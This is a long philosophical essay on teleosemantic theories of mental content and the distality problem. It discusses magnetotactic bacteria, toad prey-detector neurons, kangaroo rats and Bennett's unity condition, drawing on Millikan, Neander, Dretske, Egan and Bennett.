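Even if the content concerns the water, it may not be specifically about oxygen. The magnets can't detect oxygen, and oxygen is only one of the things that matter at the right depth. Marcano, a researcher quoted by Analytica-world, suggests that the compass helps the cells find the best level for their nutritional needs. So the content might be *less oxygen this way*, *better feeding this way* or *the place to live is this way*. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory deals with the nearer links but not with this problem, because several properties of the same place help explain why going there was good for the organism.

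A more extreme worry is that Millikan's contents will be absurdly detailed. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow standing nearby, so perhaps its state means *food that is uninfected, with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system couldn't have the function of producing states that match such a specific condition, since nothing that reaches the eye carries information about infections and crows. Applied to the bacterium, this reply allows oxygen as the content but may also allow other contents. The magnetic field carries information about oxygen only because the two happen to be aligned in that region, and it may carry information about food, darkness and the absence of surface predators there in the same way.

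The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about contents of this kind. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would walk eagerly into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

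A bacterium that follows a bar magnet up into the oxygen is in much the same position. Millikan accepts the result for the kimu and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. She says a tortoise can think that there is food in some direction, although being nutritious is an invisible property that can't act on its eyes. Carolyn Price defends her on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But liking the sight of red seems a good enough reason. A bacterium has no reasons at all, so if the purpose of attributing content is to make behaviour reasonable, attributing it to a single cell achieves little.

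Papineau's recent version of the theory may give a more modest result. He takes the content from a system's specific function, the most immediate thing it is supposed to do as a unit. If the magnets and the swimming machinery bring a cell to the bottom and the bottom is full of oxygen, one could say that they worked properly and the surroundings caused the failure. Their specific function would then be to take the cell down, and the chain's direction would mean only *down is this way*. That content is still about the world outside the cell, and both the bar magnet and the change of hemisphere could make it false. This reading is right only if the unit's function is descent rather than escape from oxygen, and the cell's anatomy doesn't obviously settle which it is.

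### Whether there is any content to assign

Some philosophers would prefer to assign no content at all. In earlier work, Papineau doubted whether it is appropriate to talk of representation in simple biological systems that lack the structure of beliefs and desires. According to Artiga in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, even Millikan has described cases like this one as representations "in the way zero is a number". Artiga thinks this concedes too much, and argues that many simple detectors are full representations because attributing content to them helps to explain behaviour, guides research and allows for error.

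Artiga's main example is AN2, a cricket neuron that fires in response to the ultrasound of a hunting bat and makes the cricket steer away. Researchers who assumed that its firing carried a message asked which feature of the firing mattered, and found that short bursts, unlike isolated spikes, reliably signalled the location of a sound. Artiga takes this as evidence that the assumption was fruitful.

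The philosopher Nicholas Shea sets a higher standard. In his theory, a representational system produces its results robustly, which partly means producing them in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely qualifies. A bacterium with only magnets seems to fail this condition, while one that also uses an oxygen sense to reach the same depth might pass. Artiga objects that robustness makes a system more reliable but isn't needed for content to explain what the system does. He adds that Shea offers only sufficient conditions for representation, so a system that fails them may still represent something.

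The cricket's AN2 neuron is a better example for Artiga than the magnetic chain is. AN2 sends a signal that changes what the cricket's muscles do, whereas the chain sends no signal to the swimming machinery. The chain physically turns the cell, as it would if the cell were dead, and the machinery pushes in the same way whichever direction the cell is facing. Millikan's theory requires a consumer that responds to the representation in specific ways, but the chain changes only where the pushing takes the cell. A defender can say that this is enough, since the direction of travel is what matters to the bacterium, but a weathervane bolted to the rudder of a toy boat would steer it in much the same way, and few people would say that the rudder is using a message about the wind.

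## The toad's prey detector: functions to respond to something

Unlike the bacterium's magnetic chain, a toad's brain sends signals to the muscles that catch its prey. Biologists have recorded the activity of the cells that produce these signals in hunting toads. Karen Neander used the results to develop a theory on which the content of a perceptual state depends on what the animal's senses have the function of responding to. In *A Mark of the Mental*, she applies the theory only to simple perceptual states that involve no concepts, so the toad is one of its central cases.

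The example goes back to research on frogs. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reported that a frog will starve to death among motionless food. Frogs choose food only by its size and movement, and they leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

### Bars that move lengthwise and crosswise

*Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) analyses experiments on which moving shapes a common toad treats as prey. A black shape moved horizontally at a steady speed against a white background, seven centimetres from the toad's eye. The smallest shape was a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres. The experimenters stretched it to two, four, eight or ten times that length, either along the direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or vertically. They called the vertical bars "antiworms".

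A hunting toad turns towards its prey, follows it, fixes its eyes on it and snaps. Toads seldom turn towards things they don't treat as prey, so the experimenters counted the turns per minute. The 20 toads turned more often as the bar grew longer in the direction of movement, up to a limit, and less often as it grew longer across that direction. A bar's orientation matters only relative to its direction of movement. Ewert explains in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a horizontal bar is wormlike if it moves horizontally but an antiworm if it moves vertically.

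To measure how well a toad or a cell distinguishes the two, Ewert and colleagues calculated

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the average response to a lengthwise bar and A is the average response to the same bar moving crosswise. D is 1 if only the lengthwise bar produces a response and 0 if both produce the same response. A toad that turned three times as often towards the lengthwise bar would score 0.5.

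The researchers also recorded from six types of nerve cell in paralysed toads. Some were in the retina, and the rest were in two brain areas that receive signals from it, the optic tectum and the pretectal thalamus. For each type, the researchers plotted the average firing rate against the length of the bar and calculated the correlation between this curve and the curve for the toads' turning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves had the same shape.

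| Cell type | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation, lengthwise bars | Correlation, crosswise bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six cell types match the toads' behaviour equally well for lengthwise bars, so only the crosswise bars distinguish them. The T5(2) cells match best, but the table alone is modest evidence that they identify prey, because each curve rests on only five lengths and the R2 cells in the retina match nearly as well.

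Recordings from freely moving toads are more convincing. When a lengthwise bar entered the part of the toad's view that a T5(2) cell covers, the cell's firing rose sharply, and the toad began to turn just after the peak. A crosswise bar produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Schürg-Pfeiffer also found, in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, that these cells fire before a toad turns or snaps, and that their peak firing rate depends on the toad's motivation and attention.

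Ewert describes two interventions that support the same conclusion. When experimenters destroyed tissue in the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the tectum, both the T5(2) cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms, and the toads treated every moving object as prey. When experimenters passed a current through the layer of the tectum that contains these cells, toads made prey-catching movements with no prey present.

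The firing of T5(2) cells is therefore a good candidate for R, the brain state whose content is in question. Ewert calls them prey detectors rather than worm detectors because they respond best, but not only, to wormlike movement. In his view, their firing measures the probability that an object belongs to the toad's category of prey.

### Functions that include a trigger

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Justin Garson gives a rough statement of Neander's theory: R is about C if and only if some mechanism has the function of producing R in response to C. In the toad, the mechanism includes the optic nerve and other structures that lead to the T5(2) cells. According to Neander, the firing of these cells represents that a small, elongated object is moving parallel to its longest axis.

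The black bars fit that description, so the toads in the experiments represented them correctly. R misrepresents when an electric current makes the cells fire with nothing there. It also misrepresents when a toad with a damaged thalamus responds to a crosswise bar, because a damaged mechanism keeps its function, just as a pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

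Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander prefers this content to *food* because toad food that doesn't look and move like a worm won't make the cells fire. Neander adds that a theory of vision is mainly meant to explain how the brain processes what the eyes receive, not why snapping is reasonable. She also rejects Dretske's 1988 idea that a state's content is whatever is most probable when the state occurs. A wormlike object *somewhere ahead* is always at least as probable as one *in that spot*, so this idea would make the content much less precise about location than the toad's aim.

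Critics object that this theory gets teleosemantics backwards. A part's selected-effects function is one of its effects, such as the heart's pumping. But the worm causes R and is not an effect of anything in the toad's brain. If functions are effects, it seems that no function could determine which of its causes R is about.

Neander answers that a function has to involve an effect but can also include what triggers it. Selection can favour a *disposition*, a tendency to produce a certain output when a certain input occurs. She calls this kind of function a *response function*. For example, the pineal gland secretes melatonin mainly in the dark. A gland that secreted as much melatonin at random hours would not reliably indicate when it was night.

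Suppose two ancestral toads each made the same snapping movement a hundred times a night, one when wormlike things passed and the other at random. Only the first ate well. If selection favoured the first toad, it favoured the connection between passing worms and snaps, since the toads differed only in when they snapped. The critics are right that functions involve effects, but an effect such as a snap may be useful only when it follows the right cause.

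Response functions also account for error, which the parity reply left out. A metal strip in a drawer responds to temperature, but it can't respond wrongly because it has no function of doing so. The toad's visual system can respond wrongly because selection gave it a response function, and with it a standard it can fail to meet.

### The same function for worms and their images

The two-toad example applies equally to retinal images, because the successful toad's snaps also followed worm-shaped images and the other toad's did not. By Neander's definition, the visual system therefore also has the function of producing R in response to those images, so the distality problem returns.

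Artiga describes the same difficulty in dragonflies. Certain dragonfly neurons fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction across the right part of the insect's view. Their firing steers the dragonfly, which catches its prey about 95% of the time. We can explain why selection favoured these neurons by citing either the mosquitoes they help to catch or the patterns of light that mosquitoes cast on the dragonfly's eye.

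Ewert's experiments don't show whether toads respond to the bar or to its image on the retina. Every lengthwise bar also produced an elongated moving image, so the two varied together. The experimenters gave the bars' sizes in millimetres for the behavioural tests, but in degrees of visual angle, which determine the size of the image, for the recordings from paralysed toads.

Toads snap at the front end of a black bar that moves across a white background. But if the bar is white and the background is black, Ewert reports, they aim at the rear end and usually miss. Both times they aim at the edge where the view darkens as the bar passes. If R means *the front of the prey is there*, it is wrong about the white bar, whereas *darkening there* is right about both bars. This result may bear on which property R attributes to the bar, but it doesn't show that R is about the image on the retina, because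 the edge that causes the darkening is as much a part of the scene in front of the toad as the bar's front end is.

Neander wants a single answer to what R represents, and she offers a rule for choosing it. She could instead accept that R represents every link to which the visual system has the function of responding. Collier's argument for several contents would support this, since we may mention the image when explaining the visual circuit and the worm when explaining hunting.

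### Neander's asymmetry rule

The rule depends on a causal notion of information, on which an effect carries information about its cause but the cause doesn't carry information about the effect. Applied to the toad, it works like this:

1. List everything to which the visual system has the function of responding by producing R. The list includes the wormlike object, the light it reflects, the retinal image and the signal in the optic nerve.
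2. Take two items from the list, such as the object and the image, and ask whether either carries information about the other. The image carries information about the object, but not the other way round.
3. If only one of the two carries information about the other, remove it. The image is therefore removed.
4. Compare the remaining items in the same way until only one is left, which is the content of R.

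The light and the nerve signal are ruled out for the same reason as the image, so R is about the wormlike object. Mutual information couldn't support this rule because it is symmetric, and the comparison needs the direction that the causal notion gives it.

Neander also describes the difference in terms of means and ends. The toad's visual system responds to worms *by* responding to their images, but it doesn't respond to images by responding to worms. Under the replacement rule, this relation favours the image as the content of R, whereas Neander takes it to favour the worm.

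The two rules are symmetrical, so Neander needs a reason to prefer hers. One possible reason is that ancestral toads benefited from responding to worm-shaped images only because worms usually caused them. If shadows had usually caused those images, snapping at them would have wasted effort. The benefit of responding to worms didn't depend on images in the same way, since a toad that found worms by smell would have eaten just as well. A defender of distal content can therefore give a reason to favour the worm without assuming that R is about it.

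But if we can apply the asymmetry rule to every cause, it leads to ever more distant causes, much as the replacement rule leads to ever more internal ones. R has earlier causes than the worm, such as the egg it hatched from and the worm that laid the egg. Carolyn Price calls this the "far-out" version of the distality problem. Neander's list limits the problem because it restricts the rule to causes to which the visual system has the function of responding. This works only if we can exclude the egg from the list while including the worm.

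### The insect that turns red

Schulte calls Neander's theory arguably the most sophisticated account of its kind, but argues that it doesn't explain why perception has distal content. According to Garson, one of Schulte's objections concerns an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they catch this insect only when it is red. Selection favoured this preference because the red insects supplied potassium.

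The insect's potassium makes it red, and its redness leads to R through the toad's eyes. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of producing R in response to redness and in response to potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium but not the reverse, so the asymmetry rule excludes redness from R's content and leaves *potassium-rich insect there*. If the toad produced R in response to a potassium-free insect painted red, R would be a mistake.

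Neander can't easily accept this, because she insists that perceptual states represent visible surface properties and not hidden ones. In the ordinary case, her theory excludes *food* because an earthworm's nutritional value doesn't cause its shape or movement, and so doesn't cause R. In Schulte's case, however, the hidden property does cause the visible one.

She could change her mind and allow some perceptual states to represent hidden properties. *Potassium-rich insect there* isn't an absurd content for a toad that needs potassium. But a second population of toads could have the same eyes and brains, and eat insects that are red because of a pigment that merely accompanies potassium. Potassium would not cause R in these toads, so the theory would give their state the content *red*. The two populations would process what they saw in the same way, but their states would differ in content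 because of the insects' chemistry. That is awkward for a theory mainly concerned with explaining visual processing.

We can also extend the causal chain outward. Suppose the insect gets its potassium from a leaf, which gets it from the soil. The potassium in the soil is then an earlier cause of the redness, so the rule may imply that R is about the soil. A defender could reply that the toad benefits from an insect's potassium wherever it came from, so R's function is not to respond to the soil. The same kind of reason favoured the worm over its image, and here it stops the chain at the insect.

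However, the reply depends on what was good for the toad, which is closer to Millikan and Papineau's approach. If the benefit to the toad determines which cause R is about, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also determine which property R attributes to an ordinary worm. A worm's shape doesn't benefit a toad unless the worm is food. Neander therefore has to explain why the toad's needs matter when we choose between the insect and the soil but not when we choose between *wormlike* and *food*.

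### Choosing the more immediate cause

Schulte keeps response functions but replaces the asymmetry rule. He requires that a constancy mechanism produce R and that R's content be a natural property rather than a long list of alternatives (see the discussion of size and colour). He also adds an *immediacy condition*. If several equally natural causes remain, the content is the one closest to R in the causal chain. Redness and potassium are equally natural, but redness is closer, so R means that something red is there.

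The same condition excludes the leaf and the soil and gives both populations of toads the same content. It also makes sense for a theory of visual processing, because the toad's eyes distinguish insects by colour and can detect potassium only through colour.

On its own, though, the immediacy condition would support the regress objector. Applied to the whole causal chain, it would select a nerve signal over the image, and the image over the insect, so it can't explain why the content is outside the toad. Schulte therefore needs his other conditions to exclude everything nearer than the insect first. Immediacy then excludes candidates that are too far out.

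Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible but denies that it solves a version of the distality problem. For Garson, that problem is only about which object a state represents, and in Schulte's example everyone agrees that the object is the insect. The remaining question is which property R attributes to the insect.

Garson is right about the insect's redness and its potassium, which belong to the same object. The distinction is less clear if the causal chain continues to the leaf or the soil, which are different objects. So some cases with longer chains do raise a question about distance, even if Schulte's own example doesn't. The insect's redness and potassium are also successive links in a causal chain, so asking which property R represents can also be asking which link it represents.

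In Schulte's example, both possible contents, *red* and *potassium-rich*, are properties of things outside the toad. The difficulty of choosing between them therefore doesn't support the regress objector's claim that R is about the retina. But Neander still has a problem, because her rule selects a hidden property where she wants a visible one. Garson accepts that she and her followers should take Schulte's example seriously.

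### Whether the science needs these contents

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks Neander has won the dispute with other defenders of teleosemantics over whether the toad's state represents bugs, food or small moving things. But Egan also argues that the science of toads does not support teleosemantics, because that science needs neither selected-effects functions nor contents.

Neander argued that cognitive science already supports her theory. Physiologists explain how a body works partly by saying what its parts are for, and Neander thinks cognitive scientists use the same notion of function to explain how brains process information. Egan rejects the claim about cognitive scientists. To explain how toads recognise prey, a scientist has to find the cells responsible and specify exactly what activates them. Both tasks concern how toads work now. Biologists can say what selection favoured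 the cells for only after this work is done, so Egan thinks Neander has the order of explanation backwards.

On Egan's view, once a scientist knows what activates the T5(2) cells and what the cells do next, saying that they represent a wormlike object adds nothing of theoretical importance. Egan calls this content a gloss, a convenient way of describing the causal facts. It lets people speak of misrepresentation when something else activates the cells, and it makes toads easier to compare with creatures that have thoughts. But a scientist could explain prey recognition entirely in causal terms.

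An electric current activates T5(2) cells, and so does any moving object after damage to the thalamus. A defender of Neander can ask whether these causes belong in an account of what the cells respond to. Excluding them seems to require a distinction between normal and abnormal working, which selected-effects functions would supply.

Egan draws the distinction another way. Cognitive scientists often explain an ability by saying that the brain computes a mathematical function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input. For example, one theory of how Tunisian desert ants get home is that they compute the direction and distance of the nest from wherever they are. Egan's simplest example is an adding machine. An interpretation assigns numbers to its physical states. If it receives 57 and 43 and produces the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it produces the state for 99, it has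 made a mistake, and if damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned. Whether the machine has added correctly, made a mistake or malfunctioned does not depend on its history.

A machine that produces 99 from 57 and 43 fails to add them, but it correctly computes some other function that gives 99 for those numbers. We call the result a mistake only because we have taken the machine to be an adder. Similarly, a toad with a damaged thalamus is a good detector of movement, though it may be a poor detector of prey. Egan can answer that scientists start with a task at which the system normally succeeds, such as catching prey, and choose the computation that explains that success.

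This answer fits how Ewert and his co-workers proceeded. They compared a T5(2) cell's firing before and after the damage, without needing to know anything about the toad's ancestors. Neander could still say that the damaged toad is failing at something, regardless of which task interests the biologists. Egan's argument shows that biologists can study the toad without settling whether there is a failure of this kind, but it doesn't show that there is no such failure.

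Some writers on neuroscience are less willing to give up representation. According to an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, simple circuits such as the one behind the blink reflex only need to respond to a stimulus, whereas image-forming vision requires internal representations. The toad is hard to classify because its visual system combines signals from many receptors and distinguishes shapes, as image-forming vision does. But in Egan's summary of the research, T5(2) firing makes the toad turn without further processing, which is more like a reflex.

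Even if Egan is right, the regress objector can't conclude that R is about the retina. If a causal account of prey-catching doesn't need the content *wormlike object there*, it doesn't need *worm-shaped image there* either. It can describe the causal chain from the worm to the light, the image and the nerve signal without specifying which of them R is about.

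## An animal that recognises the same thing in several ways

Toads find worms by sight, and the simplified magnetic bacterium relies only on its magnets. Dretske's solution to the distality problem begins with an animal that can detect the same thing in more than one way. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and later learns to detect them by smell. Suppose that any one of these senses is enough to produce the same brain state, R, which makes the rat jump away.

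The causal chain from the snake to R now has three branches that meet at R, which makes the replacement rule harder to apply. The rule requires a link Y through which all of the snake's effects on the rat pass, and no single sense is such a link. A rat that can't hear the rattle may still see the snake, and a rat in the dark may still hear the rattle.

### Indicating the snake without indicating its sound

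Dretske argues that R can indicate the snake without indicating any of the conditions in between. In his strict sense, R indicates a condition only if R never occurs without it, given whatever we hold fixed. Suppose that a snake is nearby half the time. Each of the rat's three senses responds only when a snake is there, but misses 40% of snakes, independently of the others. All three miss a snake 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so R occurs for 93.6% of snakes.

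Whenever R occurs, there is a snake. But the rat hears only 60% of snakes, so when R occurs, the probability that the rat has heard one is 0.60 / 0.936, or about 64%. The figure is the same for sight and smell. R therefore indicates the snake but not its sound, appearance or smell, whereas the doorbell's sound carried information about the button by way of the ringing.

Dretske also allows the routes to belong to a single sense that uses several signs of the same thing. A rat that could recognise a snake either by its markings or by its movement would qualify.

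### Three signals that can mislead

Few real signs are perfectly reliable, and by 1986 Dretske no longer required them to be. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater 1990) quotes Dretske's description of natural signs as "more or less reliable indicators". So the argument should still hold when signs are sometimes wrong.

Suppose again that a snake is nearby half the time. This time each of the three signals mismatches the snake's presence 10% of the time. The errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, and R follows the majority. R then matches the snake whenever at least two signals do:

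0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

R fails to match the sound only when sight and smell both differ from the sound. This happens when the sound is right and the other two are wrong (probability 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009), or when the sound is wrong and the other two are right (probability 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081). The total is 0.09, so R matches the sound 91% of the time.

| Compared with R | Match | Shared information |
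|---|---|---|
| The snake | 97.2% | 0.82 bits |
| Any one signal | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| All three signals together | Fix R completely | 1 bit |

In the smoke alarm, the fire could share at most as much information with the response as the current in the sensor did. Here the snake shares more information with R than any single signal does, because errors in different senses tend to cancel out. The data processing inequality still holds. It applies to the chain from the snake to the whole pattern of signals to R, and the whole pattern shares more information with R than the snake does.

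Whether R matches the snake more often than it matches each signal depends on how the rat combines its signals. In Dretske's description, any one signal is enough to produce R. That works poorly with these error rates, because at least one of the three senses gives a false alarm 27.1% of the time when no snake is present. R then matches the snake 86.4% of the time, slightly less than the 86.5% for each signal. But the same arrangement works well in the earlier example, where the senses missed snakes but never gave false alarms. There, R matches the snake 96.8% of the time and each signal only 83.2%.

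So having several channels doesn't automatically favour the distal condition over an internal proxy. The distal condition is favoured when the animal combines the signals in a way that suits their errors. Selection for detecting snakes would presumably produce such a combination. If so, the fact that the snake is favoured over the proxy is some evidence of what R is for.

### The list of signals

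An objector can propose that R is about a list of signal patterns instead of any single signal. Three signals that are each present or absent can form eight patterns, and under the majority rule R occurs in exactly four of them: all three signals, or any two without the third. R might then mean *one of these four patterns is present*, which holds exactly when R occurs and concerns only the rat's senses. Under Dretske's original arrangement, the list would be *sight or sound or smell*, which R indicates in the strict sense, just as it indicates the snake.

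This resembles Fodor's disjunction problem, except that the unwanted "or" joins different effects of the same snake rather than different animals. Dretske himself recognised the difficulty. Anyone who simply rules out disjunctive contents has to justify doing so, and Garson and Schulte disagree about whether the restriction is justified.

Dretske answers that some animals can learn. A rat can acquire new triggers for R by association. Suppose a young rat jumps only at the sight or sound of a snake. After several encounters it also jumps at the smell, and later perhaps at a particular kind of track in the sand. If R were about the list of triggers, its content would have changed with each addition, although the rat went on using R in the same way. The list is finite at any moment, but it changes over the rat's life, whereas R indicates the snake throughout. Dretske concludes that if R has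 a content that stays the same over time, that content is the snake.

Slater raises a difficulty about what drives this kind of learning, citing an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla. Two groups of rats heard a tone that always came with an electric shock, and one group also received shocks without the tone. Rescorla measured learning by whether the tone made the rats press a bar less. It didn't in the group that received the extra shocks, although those rats had been shocked more often overall. Dretske's strict definition requires only that the tone never occur without the shock, so the tone indicated a shock for both groups. But the rats' learning also depended on how often the shock came without the tone.

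This corrects Dretske's account of learning but doesn't undermine his use of it. An animal seems to recruit a sign because something is more likely when the sign is present, which is closer to correlation than to strict indication. For the rat, that something could still be the snake.

### Critics of the appeal to learning

Slater objects, more seriously, that learning and a content that stays constant over time are not enough to make misrepresentation possible. She considers error a general problem for theories in which a state's content depends on what it indicates, which Loewer calls indicator semantics in *From Information to Intentionality*.

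Dretske needs R to have the *function* of indicating snakes, so that R keeps its content when the rat learns a bad sign. Suppose a leaking pipe happens to hiss whenever a snake is nearby, and the rat learns to jump at the hiss. The snakes then move away, but the pipe keeps hissing and the rat keeps jumping. We want to say that R is now often wrong. But if R's content is whatever R has reliably accompanied throughout the rat's life, the content is no longer *snake*, because R has also accompanied the pipe's hiss.

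Even without bad learning, an opponent can ask why we should attribute the constant content to R rather than a changing one. R has a definite list of triggers today. Perhaps it is about that list today and about a longer list next year, just as the word "now" picks out a different time whenever someone says it. Garson names Loewer and Dennett among those who have disputed the details of Dretske's argument, and thinks Dretske invited this reply by talking as if a state might have both a constant content and a changing one.

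Dennett's disagreement with Dretske is more fundamental. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) explains that Dennett sees basing content on learning as a rival to his own attempt to base it on evolution. Dennett's leading example is a vending machine that can't distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas. It is used for years in the United States, then moved to Panama and used there for years. At first its accepting state counts as a mistake when someone inserts a quarter-balboa, but later it counts as a mistake when someone inserts a quarter. The machine's mechanism hasn't changed, and the difference depends on what its owners want it for.

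Dennett thinks animals are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners. What an animal's state is about depends on what selection favoured its parts for, and if selection doesn't settle this, no further fact does. On this view, learning gives the rat more ways to enter R but can't supply a deeper fact about what R means. Dretske was looking for such a fact, and Dennett denies that there is one even for people.

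### What the learning mechanism is for

Garson's repair of Dretske's argument also relies on selection. In teleosemantics, he says, a state's content should match a mechanism's function. Different rats learn different signs, so no mechanism that the species shares has the function of producing R in response to *sight or sound or smell*. The shared mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits. So no finite list of stimuli is the right content for R, even at a single moment, which rules out a changing list as an alternative to the constant content.

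The repair deals with the list, but Garson's wording still allows a different proxy. "Whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits" still describes effects on the rat's senses. An objector can propose the content *a sign that I have recruited is present*, which isn't a list and doesn't change as the rat learns. Similarly, the total electrical input to the cells that produce R triggers R whichever senses supply it.

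When the rat jumps at the pipe's hiss, it is responding to a sign it has recruited, and the input to the cells is high, so R is correct on either proposal. Someone who thinks R represents snakes can reply that the association mechanism did its job badly, because recruiting new signs benefited ancestral rats only when those signs occurred with snakes. If the mechanism's function is to recruit signs *of snakes*, it should not have recruited the hiss, and R misrepresents.

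The objector may reply that the rat never compares a smell with a snake. It recruits the smell because the smell accompanied a sight or sound that already triggered R, so perhaps the mechanism is for recruiting stimuli that accompany the old triggers. The mechanism may well work this way. But a patterned shape, a rattle and a smell have little in common except that snakes produce them, and the reply doesn't explain why they occur together or why treating them alike helped ancestral rats.

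In this respect the rat is a better case for distal content than the toad. Neander's defender also had to appeal to what benefited the toad's ancestors, but worm-shaped images resemble one another, so one could describe the function of the toad's visual system in terms of the image alone. Any description of the rat's function that omits the snake either becomes a list of cues that learning will make out of date or fails to explain which cues belong on the list.

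### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett agrees that variety matters but draws a different lesson from it. He asks when we are entitled to explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks, and he believes the answer depends on how the animal behaves, or would behave, in various environments. He doesn't believe it has to mention the animal's ancestors, since people attributed thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

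His starting point is the thermostat. Dennett allows us to say that at noon the thermostat noticed that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. A mechanical explanation of the same event is more precise and rests on principles that apply far more widely. Bennett asks why we should ever prefer an explanation in terms of wants and thoughts, and considers four answers:

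- Some movements have no physical explanation. Nobody believes this any longer, he says.
- We often don't know the physical explanation and have to make do.
- We need no justification, because we may look at a system in whatever way we like.
- The explanation brings out a pattern that a physical explanation would miss.

Bennett thinks Dennett often writes as if the third answer were enough, when he should rely on the last one. The *unity condition* makes the last answer a requirement, so that attributing wants and thoughts is legitimate only if it unifies episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

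A simple sea creature fails the test. A trace of a certain chemical, C, always makes it wave its tentacles and draw them in to its mouth, which may well feed it. But a single kind of input always leads to a single kind of movement, and adding that the creature wants food and thinks it can get some tells us nothing more about its behaviour.

An animal might sometimes smell food, sometimes hear it and sometimes see it, and might run, swim, climb or kill to get it. The sensory inputs share no feature that distinguishes them from the inputs on other occasions, and neither do the movements. We can unify the occasions on which the animal acts only by saying that on each it could do something that would get it food, and we can unify the movements only by saying that each got it food. Since both descriptions have to mention food, we are entitled to mention food in saying what the animal wants and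 thinks.

Thermostats fail the condition for the same reason as the sea creature. A single mechanism connects a change in the strip to a change in the furnace, so attributing wants and thoughts to the thermostat wouldn't unify anything. Bennett accepts that there is a real but abstract similarity between a thermostat and an animal that pursues a goal. He says that his objection doesn't depend on the thermostat being an artefact, and that a machine with sufficiently complex behaviour could meet the condition. The condition is a matter of degree, but he holds that some things don't meet it at all.

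A system's failing the test doesn't support the regress objection. If the thermostat has no thoughts about the room, it has none about its strip either. Bennett says that behaviour doesn't support attributing thoughts about getting food if a single kind of stimulus, such as a particular smell or patch in the visual field, is present on every relevant occasion. He doesn't attribute thoughts about the smell or the patch instead.

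### The comparison set

So far the description fits only an animal that never makes mistakes. When a fox pounces on leaves rustling in the wind, there is no food there and it gets none, so the episode doesn't belong with the successful ones. But we want to say that the fox was trying to get food and made a mistake.

To allow for this, Bennett gives each episode a *comparison set*. It contains the environments that meet two requirements:

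1. Given the animal's senses and the differences it can detect, they are significantly similar to the environment it is actually in.
2. Each of them really does offer the animal some way to get food.

An episode counts as food-seeking if the animal moves in a way that would probably bring it food in an environment from this set. For the fox, the set includes places where a mouse is rustling the leaves. Pouncing there would probably catch the mouse, so the pounce counts. The actual environment usually belongs to the set, and when it doesn't, the animal has made a mistake.

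The first requirement depends on the animal's senses, so the proximal stimulus determines which environments resemble the fox's on any one occasion. To the fox, wind in the leaves is similar to a mouse in the leaves because the two sound alike. An objector may conclude that the fox is responding only to the stimulus. But the stimuli on other occasions, such as the smell of a nest or the sight of a rabbit, don't resemble the rustling. The second requirement, which concerns food, makes all of these episodes food-seeking.

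The comparison set doesn't settle the content by itself, because we could define a different set for each proposed goal. Bennett considers an animal that usually catches flies but sometimes takes in a windblown piece of bark the size of a fly. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We could also say that it is never wrong, because it thinks *fly* when it gets a fly and *bark* when it gets bark, or always thinks *fly or bark*, or always thinks *something small and dark*.

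Dennett would choose between them by asking why evolution selected the behaviour. Bennett looks first at the animal's other behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that getting flies is a fairly permanent goal for it, and so that it mistook the bark for a fly. If it never meets flies or bark in any other way, perhaps we shouldn't attribute thoughts to it here at all, or should say that it correctly thinks it is getting something small and dark. Bennett isn't troubled by this, because a theory that sometimes attributes error doesn't have to do so in every case.

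The same method can distinguish more sophisticated contents. When a monkey gives a warning cry because a leopard is near, and its companions climb trees, it may have wanted them to believe that there was a leopard, or only to climb. If its cries sometimes lead the others to do different things that also make sense when a leopard is near, then the information about the leopard unifies the cries, but climbing doesn't. Bennett adds that his method won't always single out one content, and that where no evidence could decide between two contents, there is no fact about which is right.

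The kangaroo rat passes the test less easily than the food-seeker. If it always jumps in the same way, three kinds of input lead to one kind of movement, and a short list of triggers describes its behaviour quite well. The case for saying that it responds to snakes is stronger if it also freezes when a snake is far off, takes a longer path home when one blocks the entrance to its burrow, and learns new signs of snakes. Referring to snakes then unifies what triggers the behaviour and what it achieves, while a list of the separate connections between inputs and movements becomes long.

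### A fact about the animal or a convenient description

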